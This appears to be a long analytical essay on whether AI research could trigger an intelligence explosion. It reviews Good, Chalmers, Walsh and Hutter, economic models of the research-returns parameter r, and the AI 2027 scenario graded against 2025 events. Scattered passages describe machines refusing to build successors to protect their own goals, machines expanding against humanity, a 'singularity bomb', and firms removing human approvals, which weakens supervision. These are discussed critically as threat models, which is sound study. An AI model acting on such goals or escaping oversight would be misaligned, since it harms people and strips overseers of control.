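The table also measures progress in generations rather than years. If each generation takes a year to build, 49 generations take 49 years, but if each takes a month, they take about four years. Good's premises don't include the length of a generation, which depends partly on how long developers need to train and test a new system.

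### Whether research gets harder faster than researchers improve

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replies that a small difference in ability can make a large difference to what someone designs. Turing helped invent the computer, and an average person would have designed nothing comparable. Chalmers thinks a 10 per cent gain in ability could produce breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10 per cent.

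The example shows that unusual ability can have enormous effects, but not that the effects continue at the same rate for dozens of generations. Turing also worked when the basic ideas of computing were still undiscovered. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor the philosopher Nick Bostrom overcomes the case for scepticism. This criticism seems fair for the proportionality thesis, an empirical claim that Chalmers supports mainly with intuition and the comparison with Turing.

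The evidence about research in general is better, and it mostly points towards diminishing returns. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) compared progress in several fields with the number of researchers working on it. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but only because companies kept hiring researchers. Maintaining that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

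A fixed number of equally able researchers therefore could not keep up the same rate of progress, but Good's machines would not be a fixed group. An 18-fold increase in research effort over about 20 doublings means that each doubling took roughly 15 per cent more effort than the one before. If machines did all the research, and doubling the density of chips also doubled the amount of research they could do, effort would rise by 100 per cent per doubling, when only 15 per cent more was needed. If the last doubling had taken two years, the next would take about 14 months and the one after that about 8 months.

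These assumptions are much too generous. Companies can't replace every chip the moment a better one exists, and new chips require factories as well as ideas. Still, the calculation shows that diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion. An explosion depends on whether each advance adds more research ability than the next one requires. Economists call the corresponding number for AI software r, and their estimates are much more relevant to Good's argument than the history of chips.

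Walsh has another objection, which he considers one of the strongest, that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Neural networks became much better at recognising speech, but this did not help them to improve neural networks. People also find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to learn how to learn better, and their average scores on intelligence tests rose only slowly during the twentieth century.

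The comparison with people is weak because people can't inspect and edit their own brains. AI developers can change a program, run the old and new versions side by side and keep whichever works better. Walsh's point about speech recognition was a good one in 2016, but programming is different because it is a large part of AI research. AI systems now do much of that programming. They still need research judgement, such as deciding which experiments are worth running, which excellent programming skills don't guarantee.

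In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Mohamed El Louadi (2025) claimed that sixty years had produced no examples of Good's process. He argued that people had come up with every major new design, and that experiments in self-improvement had stalled after one or two cycles. But the absence of an intelligence explosion before machines could do research is weak evidence against his argument, since Good predicted one only once they could.

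El Louadi also cites annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose. But no system can score above 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as scores approach the top, whether or not the systems are improving more slowly. His better point is that developers had been using rapidly growing amounts of money and hardware to make progress. That kind of progress could be very fast without being self-sustaining.

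### Speed, intelligence and who would notice

Hutter argues that running a mind on a faster computer doesn't necessarily make it more intelligent. If the machine speeds up but its environment doesn't, it has more time to think about each observation but receives fewer observations per hour of its own thinking. He expects its decisions to improve, though perhaps only up to a limit. Walsh makes the same point with an example adapted from Vinge, saying that a dog with a very fast mind would still be unlikely to play chess.

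Chalmers accepts the distinction but replies that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion. This seems right. A team of machines no cleverer than human researchers but able to do a year's thinking in a week could transform any field where thinking is the main constraint. It would help much less in a field where researchers spend most of the year waiting for experiments.

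Hutter also argues that an intelligence explosion could happen without either participants or outside observers experiencing it as one. He imagines a society of simulated people running on ever faster computers. If the computers speed up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside can record events in the simulation and replay them in slow motion, but they fall further behind. Eventually they might see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random to anyone who can't decode it.

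This puzzle depends on the simulated society being almost sealed off from the outside world. Machines doing AI research would have to interact with that world, for example by running experiments and getting new chips, and people could judge them by the results. Someone who can't follow a chess program's calculations can still see that it wins. Chalmers defines intelligence by behaviour for much the same reason, since a system whose output seemed superintelligent would transform the world whether or not it was truly intelligent.

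Hutter also describes a scenario that nobody could miss, which he calls an outward explosion. Machines turn more and more matter into computers and compete with people for resources. People might flee for a while, but the machines would eventually expand too fast for them to escape. It would make little difference to them whether they could recognise the process as an increase in intelligence.

His other doubt is more important for recent debates. He thinks an intelligence explosion on a fixed amount of hardware is implausible, even if the algorithms improve. He offers little support for this, and better algorithms have repeatedly let developers get the same performance from less computing. But those improvements came while the total amount of hardware was growing rapidly, so they don't show how far algorithms could improve without more hardware.

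### Limits on intelligence

Hutter prefers to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He and a colleague turned this definition into a score between zero and one, so intelligence measured this way can't increase infinitely. A theoretical agent called AIXI, which would need infinite computing power, has the highest possible score.

Games show why such a maximum might exist. In noughts and crosses, a perfect strategy is easy to learn, and no superintelligence could play better. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it by searching every possible game would take far too much computing. Players can keep getting closer to perfection, though each improvement matters less once they are close to it.

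Hutter doesn't think this settles the matter, since nobody knows where people fall on the scale. If they are far below the top, a machine could become incomprehensibly more intelligent than they are and still score below one. He doubts that people are near the top but can't rule it out. He also points out that a tiny advantage can decide a contest, as in many sports.

Walsh adds physical limits, such as the speed of light, and limits that emerge in complex systems. An example of the latter is Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. He sees no reason to assume that human intelligence is either close to a limit or far below it. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the limit so recently. Human brains also have to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts of power, constraints that don't apply to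 data centres.

Some problems also become so much harder as they grow that faster computers help little. Suppose that solving a problem with n parts takes 2ⁿ steps. A computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more parts in the same time. Walsh notes that even exponential progress would not be enough for problems whose difficulty grows faster than exponentially, and that no computer, however fast, can solve an undecidable problem.

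He also accepts that AI systems often use shortcuts that work well in practice, although even the best shortcuts have limits. The bigger problem with this objection is that the same mathematics applies to people. A machine doesn't have to solve every problem to surpass them, and it can be dangerous without being able to predict everything.

Walsh expected machines to reach superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years of 2016, but he doubted that their progress would run away. He thought people might have to program much of that intelligence painstakingly themselves, and that the effect on society could then be less dramatic than optimists or pessimists predict. His objections mostly concern the speed of the transition and give little reason to doubt that superhuman machines are feasible.

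### Many agents instead of one machine

Good wrote about a single machine that designs its successor. James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2026), writing in *Science*, expect intelligence to grow through interactions among many AI agents and people, rather than through one mind that keeps improving itself. Human knowledge grew in a similar way. People who specialise and share their results can design a modern computer chip, which no individual could design from nothing.

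This could make an explosion easier or harder. A society of agents can try many ideas at once, and it can become more capable even if none of its members does. Hutter agrees that larger societies can invent more in a given time, but he sees no clear relationship between how many individuals make a decision and how intelligent it is. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but it isn't obvious that colonies keep getting more intelligent as they grow. Agents that repeat one another's mistakes would add much less than you'd expect from their number.

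If people remain an essential part of the system, their speed also limits it. A thousand agents proposing experiments overnight will not help much if three people have to approve each one. Companies would then have a strong incentive to remove the approvals, which would speed up progress and weaken supervision.

Good's condition about docility is also harder to apply to a group. People could ask one machine how to keep it under control, but a group of agents can behave in ways that none of its members planned or could explain. On the other hand, separate agents could check one another's work, and people might find it easier to stop a few of them than a single system that everything depends on.

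### Speed, dates and goals

Even if Chalmers's argument is sound, it doesn't establish that the transition would be as fast as the word "explosion" suggests. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. Superintelligence could arrive 40 years after the first AI+ without contradicting any of his premises. That would be an extraordinary change, but it wouldn't compress years of AI progress into months. He also argues for a faster transition, because AI+ systems will probably run on hardware much faster than the brain. This makes a short transition more plausible, but we still don't know when the first AI+ would arrive or how long each later step would take.

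The argument also assumes that someone wants to build each new machine. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacles concern motivation, and Hutter agrees, though he doesn't consider them very likely. People might decide not to build AI+, or governments might prevent it. When Chalmers raised this with cadets and staff at the US Military Academy at West Point, they agreed that their government would not try to prevent it, because a ban would make it more likely that a foreign power built it first.

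The machines might also refuse to design better ones, and Good mentioned a fictional machine that did. An AI+ system could have a sensible reason to refuse, since a more intelligent successor with different goals could be as dangerous to it as to people. Refusal would slow the chain of improvement only if the machine could not improve itself while keeping its goals, and no other developer had a more willing machine.

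Good's four steps don't determine what those goals would be. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that intelligence and final goals can vary largely independently, so a highly intelligent machine could pursue almost any aim. If so, people can't rely on machines to become kinder as they become more capable. Chalmers suggests giving the early systems good values, because they may pass those values on to the systems they create. But they could pass on bad values in the same way. He describes a "singularity bomb", a machine built mainly to destroy the planet, which creates ever more intelligent successors with the same aim until one succeeds.

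## Economic models of AI research that speeds itself up

Good's argument works only if each advance adds more research ability than the next one requires. Economists have expressed this condition as an equation, and since 2025 several groups have tried to estimate whether AI research meets it. Their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, and most are uncertain enough to be consistent with either answer.

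### The loop and the condition for acceleration

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which AI systems get better and faster at research, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers. This larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. The group, which includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, focuses on software, the part of the loop with the shortest delays.

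The automated workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of research tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's computers could supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that OpenAI uses all of that capacity for research, and that an AI system as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's systems.

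The supplement to the paper models the balance between a growing workforce and harder problems with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, t is time, and dA/dt is the rate at which quality improves. E is effective research labour, which includes people and AI systems that do equivalent work. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

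Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, E^λ / A^β. If λ and β are both 1, doubling the workforce doubles the growth rate, while doubling software quality halves it because the easiest improvements have already been made.

Once AI systems do all the research, better software also means more labour. Chan and colleagues therefore set E = kA, where k is a constant. If all the improvements reduce the compute needed to run AI, the equation follows directly, since a company can run twice as many copies on the same chips when each needs half the compute. If the improvements instead make each system more capable, they have to assume that effective labour rises in proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

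Substituting kA for E gives dA/dt = k^λ A^(1+λ−β), so the growth rate is k^λ A^(λ−β). It rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β. Economists write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the return to research effort. If r is 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls. In Sandberg's equation for growth, φ equals 1 + λ − β, so r > 1 is the same condition as φ > 1.

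### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in their example, which makes r about 1.39. When software quality doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or about 2.64, while the harder problems cut it roughly in half. Together these multiply the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last.

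Recent software improvements have halved the compute needed to train a system of a given ability about every 4.5 months, so they use 4.5 months for the first doubling. The next takes about 3.4 months and the one after that 2.6. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine, they calculate the time as:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks. The 17 months begin when AI systems take over all the research, which has not happened yet.

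If the doublings kept shortening forever, infinitely many of them would take 4.5 / (1 − 0.76) = 18.75 months in total. Software quality would reach infinity less than two months after progress had become ten times faster. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, repeat the calculation without rounding and get 19.00 months. Chan and colleagues reject reaching infinity in a finite time as physically impossible, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They also expect r to fall below 1 eventually, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

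The result depends heavily on r. The table keeps β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 123% | 30 months | never |
| 1.0 | 100% | 4.5 months | never |
| 1.1 | 93% | 2.4 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 87% | 1.3 months | 31 months |
| 1.39 | 76% | 12 days | 17 months |
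| 1.9 | 53% | 11 hours | 9 months |

Progress accelerates whether r is 1.1 or 1.9, but governments would have years to respond at 1.1 and months at 1.9. The time available also depends on how long the first doubling takes. By some estimates, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls to a third each year, so efficiency doubles every 7.6 months. If the first doubling took that long, the 17 months would become 29.

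### How uncertain r is

The values of λ and β come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared historical progress in three areas of AI research with the growth of research labour. Their central estimates of r range from about 1.2 to 1.9. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists 1.89 for language models (interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (interval 0.73 to 2.09). The interval for the third area is wider, from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the result for language models rules out fading progress at the 90 per cent level. An earlier study of computer chess by Ho and two other researchers gave 0.83.

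The estimates have other problems besides their wide intervals. Chan and colleagues point out that companies were rapidly buying more compute during the years that Ho and Whitfill studied. Some of the apparent software progress may have depended on that compute, in which case r would be lower if the amount of hardware stopped growing. The estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a system, whereas the size of the automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently they can run it.

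Other errors would instead make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better ways for a system to use tools. A more capable researcher may also be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, so assuming that labour grows only in proportion to capability could be too cautious. Ho and Whitfill counted research labour by the number of people who had published papers in a field, which could bias r in either direction.

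The average λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than two and a half times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's efforts. Some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from additional compute. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times faster instead of 17. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would fall to just below 1 and progress would not accelerate.

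Also, economists have tested the equation only against industries that grow by a few per cent a year, so applying it to software that doubles in days is a large extrapolation.

### Whether compute would limit the research

If a company ran millions of automated researchers but bought no more hardware for experiments, most of them might have to wait for compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra labour can make up for such a shortage.

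The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit each of compute and labour, the two matter equally, and labour then grows a hundredfold. If σ is 2, research effort rises about thirtyfold, because researchers, human or machine, can get by with fewer experiments. If σ is 0.5, research effort nearly doubles, and no further increase in labour can raise it beyond double.

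If σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu find the same condition for an explosion as before, that r must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute eventually stops the loop. An explosion would then be possible only if ideas became so much easier to find as software improved that human researchers alone could set one off, which they consider fairly implausible.

The estimate of σ uses figures on staff numbers, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. At these companies, compute per employee rose by about 2.6 per cent for every 1 per cent fall in the relative price of compute, so the estimate of σ was 2.58.

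But a fixed amount of compute allows fewer useful experiments as AI systems get larger. A method that works in a small system may fail in a large one, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current systems. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, measuring compute by how many such experiments a company could run, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

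The same spending supports opposite conclusions because the two versions measure the price of compute differently. Companies devoted a growing share of their budgets to compute. One version uses the price of a single calculation, which was falling fast, so companies seem to have been replacing labour with a cheaper input. The other uses the price of a full-sized experiment, which rose relative to wages because the largest training runs grew so quickly. Companies kept paying for experiments anyway, which suggests that they couldn't replace them with labour.

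Neither result is strong enough to settle the matter. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they relied on a news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company in every year used one third as much compute for research as for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-sized experiments never changed, when that number is one of the two inputs they are trying to compare. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, while Whitfill and Wu's ratio implies 25 per cent. The definitions may differ, but the gap shows that outsiders know little about how AI companies divide their compute.

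The more favourable result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this one puts σ below the dividing line of 1. The margin of error around 0.89 does include 1.

More efficient algorithms would not remove this limit by themselves. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also let companies train more powerful systems with the same compute, so a full-sized experiment still takes just as large a share of the total. Automated researchers could avoid this limit if they learned to predict the results of large experiments from smaller and smaller ones. Researchers can already do this to some extent, and how much these predictions could improve is probably the most important open question about compute.

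Training compute raises a similar problem, because some algorithms bring large gains only in large systems. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more without more hardware. They also give a good reason why this might not last. Developers have looked for algorithms that suit large systems because they were building large systems. If hardware stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed size.

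### Data and tasks that resist automation

Training also requires data. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028, internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them. In mathematics and programming, systems can learn from their own attempts because a computer can quickly check the answers. Much of AI research has the same advantage, since an AI agent can change a program and see whether it runs faster. Biology has much less of this advantage, because a cleverer researcher cannot make a cell culture grow faster.

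AI may also improve some parts of AI development much more than others. Suppose training a system involves two processes, each of which uses half the compute. If AI researchers reduce the compute for one process to almost nothing, the total falls by only about half, and further work on that process saves very little. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to be most useful where results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and less useful for designing a new kind of system.

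In an experiment that fits this expectation, Cunningham and other researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars, much sooner than it did for human contributors. The result comes from a single run on one task, so it can't show how better agents would do, but it illustrates how a research system that looks productive can run out of easy improvements.

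### Delays between rounds of research

In the worked example, the tenth doubling takes 12 days. But according to Chan and colleagues, a major training run can take three months or more. The equation omits this delay because it models research as continuous, with every improvement helping immediately.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this omission makes infinite growth look easier than it is. He calls the time needed to go once around the loop the generation time. If each round takes at least three months, at most four rounds fit into a year, and four finite improvements add up to a finite improvement, however large each one is. Capability can therefore reach infinity on a definite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

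This leaves a lot of room for rapid progress. For example, growth could still follow a double exponential, the pattern Kurzweil preferred. Ord points out that the standard equation hides this possibility because it raises A to a fixed power, and any power above 1 leads to infinity.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result in a model with a fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on research. If r is above 1, quality never becomes infinite, but it grows as a double exponential, and its logarithm is eventually multiplied by about r during each delay. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.39, the total number of doublings would eventually grow by about 39 per cent every three months. Ord is less sure that such growth would last, and thinks it would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the generation time.

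Developers can reduce the delay by improving an existing system instead of training a new one, or by using more efficient methods that reach a given level of ability with a shorter run. They still need to run experiments and check the results. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion.

Whether growth with a fixed delay counts as an intelligence explosion depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capability that becomes infinite in finite time, which a fixed delay rules out by definition. Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress compressed into months, which could still happen with a fixed delay. Someone who denies an explosion in the strict sense may therefore expect much the same future as someone who predicts one in the looser sense.

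### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to produce what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers, computing hardware or other outside inputs. They do not assume that AI does all the research.

They measure each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Better algorithms affect the rate of further improvement in two ways. They leave harder problems behind, and they make AI systems more capable, which helps with research. The total elasticity adds the two effects:

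total elasticity = direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research)

Progress accelerates by itself if the direct effect and the loop through AI add up to more than 1. In the example from Chan and colleagues, the direct effect is 1 − β, or −0.01, and the loop contributes 1.40. The total of 1.39 is well above the threshold, but only because the example assumes full automation.

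To find out where the loop stands now, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition as a product of three numbers that must exceed 1:

return to research × research gained per unit of AI capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both are tripling every year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes for each AI model from many benchmarks. Past data imply a value of about 6.5 for the last of the three numbers. The middle number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7,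 so switching to it would have to raise the company's research productivity by about 15 per cent.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at 9 per cent per point, based on a survey in which engineers at Anthropic said AI made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. Sixteen successive gains of 9 per cent produce a fourfold increase, while gains of 15 per cent would produce about a ninefold increase.

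The 9 per cent is probably too high for the period as a whole. The researchers themselves consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers gave a figure of only 1.4 to 2 times. Doubling productivity over 16 points would mean a gain of about 4 per cent per point. Faster engineers also don't speed up research in proportion, because research depends on compute as well. The survey also appeared in Anthropic's report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising.

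The threshold is just as sensitive to the assumed growth rates. The estimates they list for the growth of algorithmic efficiency include 2.5 times a year and 10 times a year. The threshold rises to about 18 per cent with the lower estimate and falls to about 7 per cent with the higher one, in which case the estimated 9 per cent would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The threshold also rises if research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, which is plausible now that companies use far more AI in research.

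The comparison of 9 with 15 is therefore weak evidence that acceleration had not become self-sustaining, and it is little help in predicting next year. It is mainly useful for showing which numbers are missing. AI progress could be fast even if a reliable result fell below the threshold, because companies can still speed it up by buying more hardware. They can pay for that hardware with revenue from better AI, which creates a slower feedback loop through the economy.

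### Cheaper systems and more capable systems

Better software can make AI cheaper to run or enable it to do new things. Ord points out that models like the one in the worked example mainly describe cheaper systems. If the number of automated researchers grows but their ability doesn't, the result is better described as an efficiency explosion than an intelligence explosion. He considers this something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

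Tadepalli thinks the difference matters because quantity can't always replace quality. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do.

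In this model, acceleration sustains itself only if both efficiency and capability improve, and the slower of the two determines whether research accelerates. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit everything else. If only capability improves, companies have to spread the same compute over more tasks without gaining more automated workers.

Each kind has its own return, which must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides an annual growth rate of 0.92 by a growth rate of research labour of 0.86, which gives 1.07. (These are continuous rates, so 0.92 means that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold in a year.)

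Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. He uses the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50 per cent success rate. From the lengths of 96 test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still requires people. If people still had to do 10 per cent of the work, one doubling would reduce that to 4 per cent. After removing the part of the trend that came from more compute, he gets a return of 3.45.

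Both returns exceed 1, but the return for efficiency only barely does. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and the interval for capability runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose.

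The random draws are more useful for showing which input matters most. Knowing the exact growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the model's uncertainty about whether progress will become self-sustaining, while knowing everything else would remove only 24 per cent. Knowing the exact growth rate of time horizons, the best-known trend in AI capability, would remove almost none, because capability is already improving fast enough in most of the draws.

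That conclusion depends on a model that leaves out the compute researchers need for experiments, which could be the tightest limit. The model also assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, so it can't describe full automation. And it treats an AI system that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task. Tadepalli acknowledges these limits, and also that his labour data start in late 2022 while his main efficiency data cover only April 2024 to November 2025.

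### Measurements that would decide the question

The papers disagree even about how fast software is improving. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling every 4.5 months, while Tadepalli uses a rate that implies a doubling every nine. Using the faster rate in his calculation would raise the return for efficiency from 1.07 to about 2.1. One rate measures the cost of training a system and the other mainly measures the cost of running one, and nobody knows how closely they are related.

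Better measurements could distinguish acceleration from fading progress:

| Measurement | Sign of acceleration | Sign of fading |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency at a fixed level of performance, compared with growth in research effort | Efficiency grows faster | Research effort grows faster |
| Research productivity gained from each new AI model | Above the threshold and rising | Below the threshold or falling |
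| Results when teams get more AI labour but no more compute for experiments | Progress keeps speeding up | Progress soon levels off |
| Gains from new algorithms when training compute stays the same | Continue | Shrink |
| Human work left in research as AI improves | Keeps shrinking quickly | Stops at a few essential tasks |

Most of this information exists only inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

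The figures that companies do publish, such as the share of code that AI writes or the hours that agents run, are not estimates of r. Li and colleagues make this point about OpenAI's reports of heavy agent use. Twice as many agents could produce twice as many useful discoveries or many more failed experiments.

Even with complete data, it would take time to tell accelerating research from steady research. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an ideal observer would have to see first, if the observer knew the starting rate and exactly how fast the acceleration would be. If each improvement makes software 10 per cent better and the other numbers match the worked example, their formula gives about 29 improvements for an error rate of 5 per cent. By then, software would be about 15 times better and roughly 12 of the 19 months would have passed.

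## The AI 2027 scenario and other forecasts against events

Outsiders can't measure r well, but some forecasters have still given dates. The best-known come from AI 2027, a scenario that a small research group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work, and his co-authors included Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Kokotajlo and Lifland said at the time that they were highly uncertain, but the scenario includes figures for 2025 and 2026, so readers can compare it with events long before its ending.

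### From automated coding to superintelligence

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. By the end of 2026, AI makes the company's software research 1.9 times as fast, and in March 2027 the company gets a superhuman coder. In later work, the group describes a similar milestone, the automated coder, as the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Programming then no longer delays the research, but people still decide which experiments to run.

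OpenBrain's next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places this roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. Such a system needs research taste, the judgement to choose the most informative experiments. Taste is especially valuable when compute is scarce, because it lets a laboratory learn more from the same number of experiments. In the scenario, the automated researchers then build better automated researchers, and the company reaches superintelligence before the end of 2027. In one of the scenario's outcomes, the AI then destroys humanity.

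The step from coding to research is the most doubtful. It may take months to find out that a research direction was a poor choice, so AI systems get much less practice at choosing research directions than at writing programs.

The year in the title was also not quite a prediction. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing, and that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one. By the time they published the scenario, the authors expected things to take longer. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Superintelligence in 2029 would therefore be later than in the scenario but close to what its lead author expected.

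In the same post, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, praises a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo described the next five years of AI. Alexander says Kokotajlo got almost everything right, with exceptions such as American limits on chip exports to China, which he predicted for mid-2024 but which came in late 2022. Alexander also helped write AI 2027, so his assessment isn't independent.

### How the authors graded 2025

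*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's early 2026 review of its own scenario, compares the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace for each numerical prediction. Overall, progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. At that rate, a development that the scenario placed 12 months away would take about 18 months.

The accuracy of the predictions varied a lot. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. Most of the descriptive predictions were accurate. For example, AI agents were impressive but unreliable, and assistants that order food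 or book travel struggled to attract users. But in the scenario OpenBrain led by three to nine months, while the leading American companies were actually within about two months of one another.

The 65 per cent figure depends on how the authors combined the results. They averaged within categories first, which gave between 58 and 66 per cent. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which was mostly on pace, and they consider compute less informative than what AI systems can do. They later raised their overall estimate to about 75 per cent, and then to a range of 70 to 90 per cent.

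Forecasters who grade themselves choose what to count and how to resolve doubtful cases. METR's coding time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in one version of the scenario's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the authors originally published, which contained an error. The forecast for the speed-up of AI research scored especially badly. A grader explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the authors had changed their minds about how much AI was helping at the start of 2025. They made their original estimate before METR published an experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

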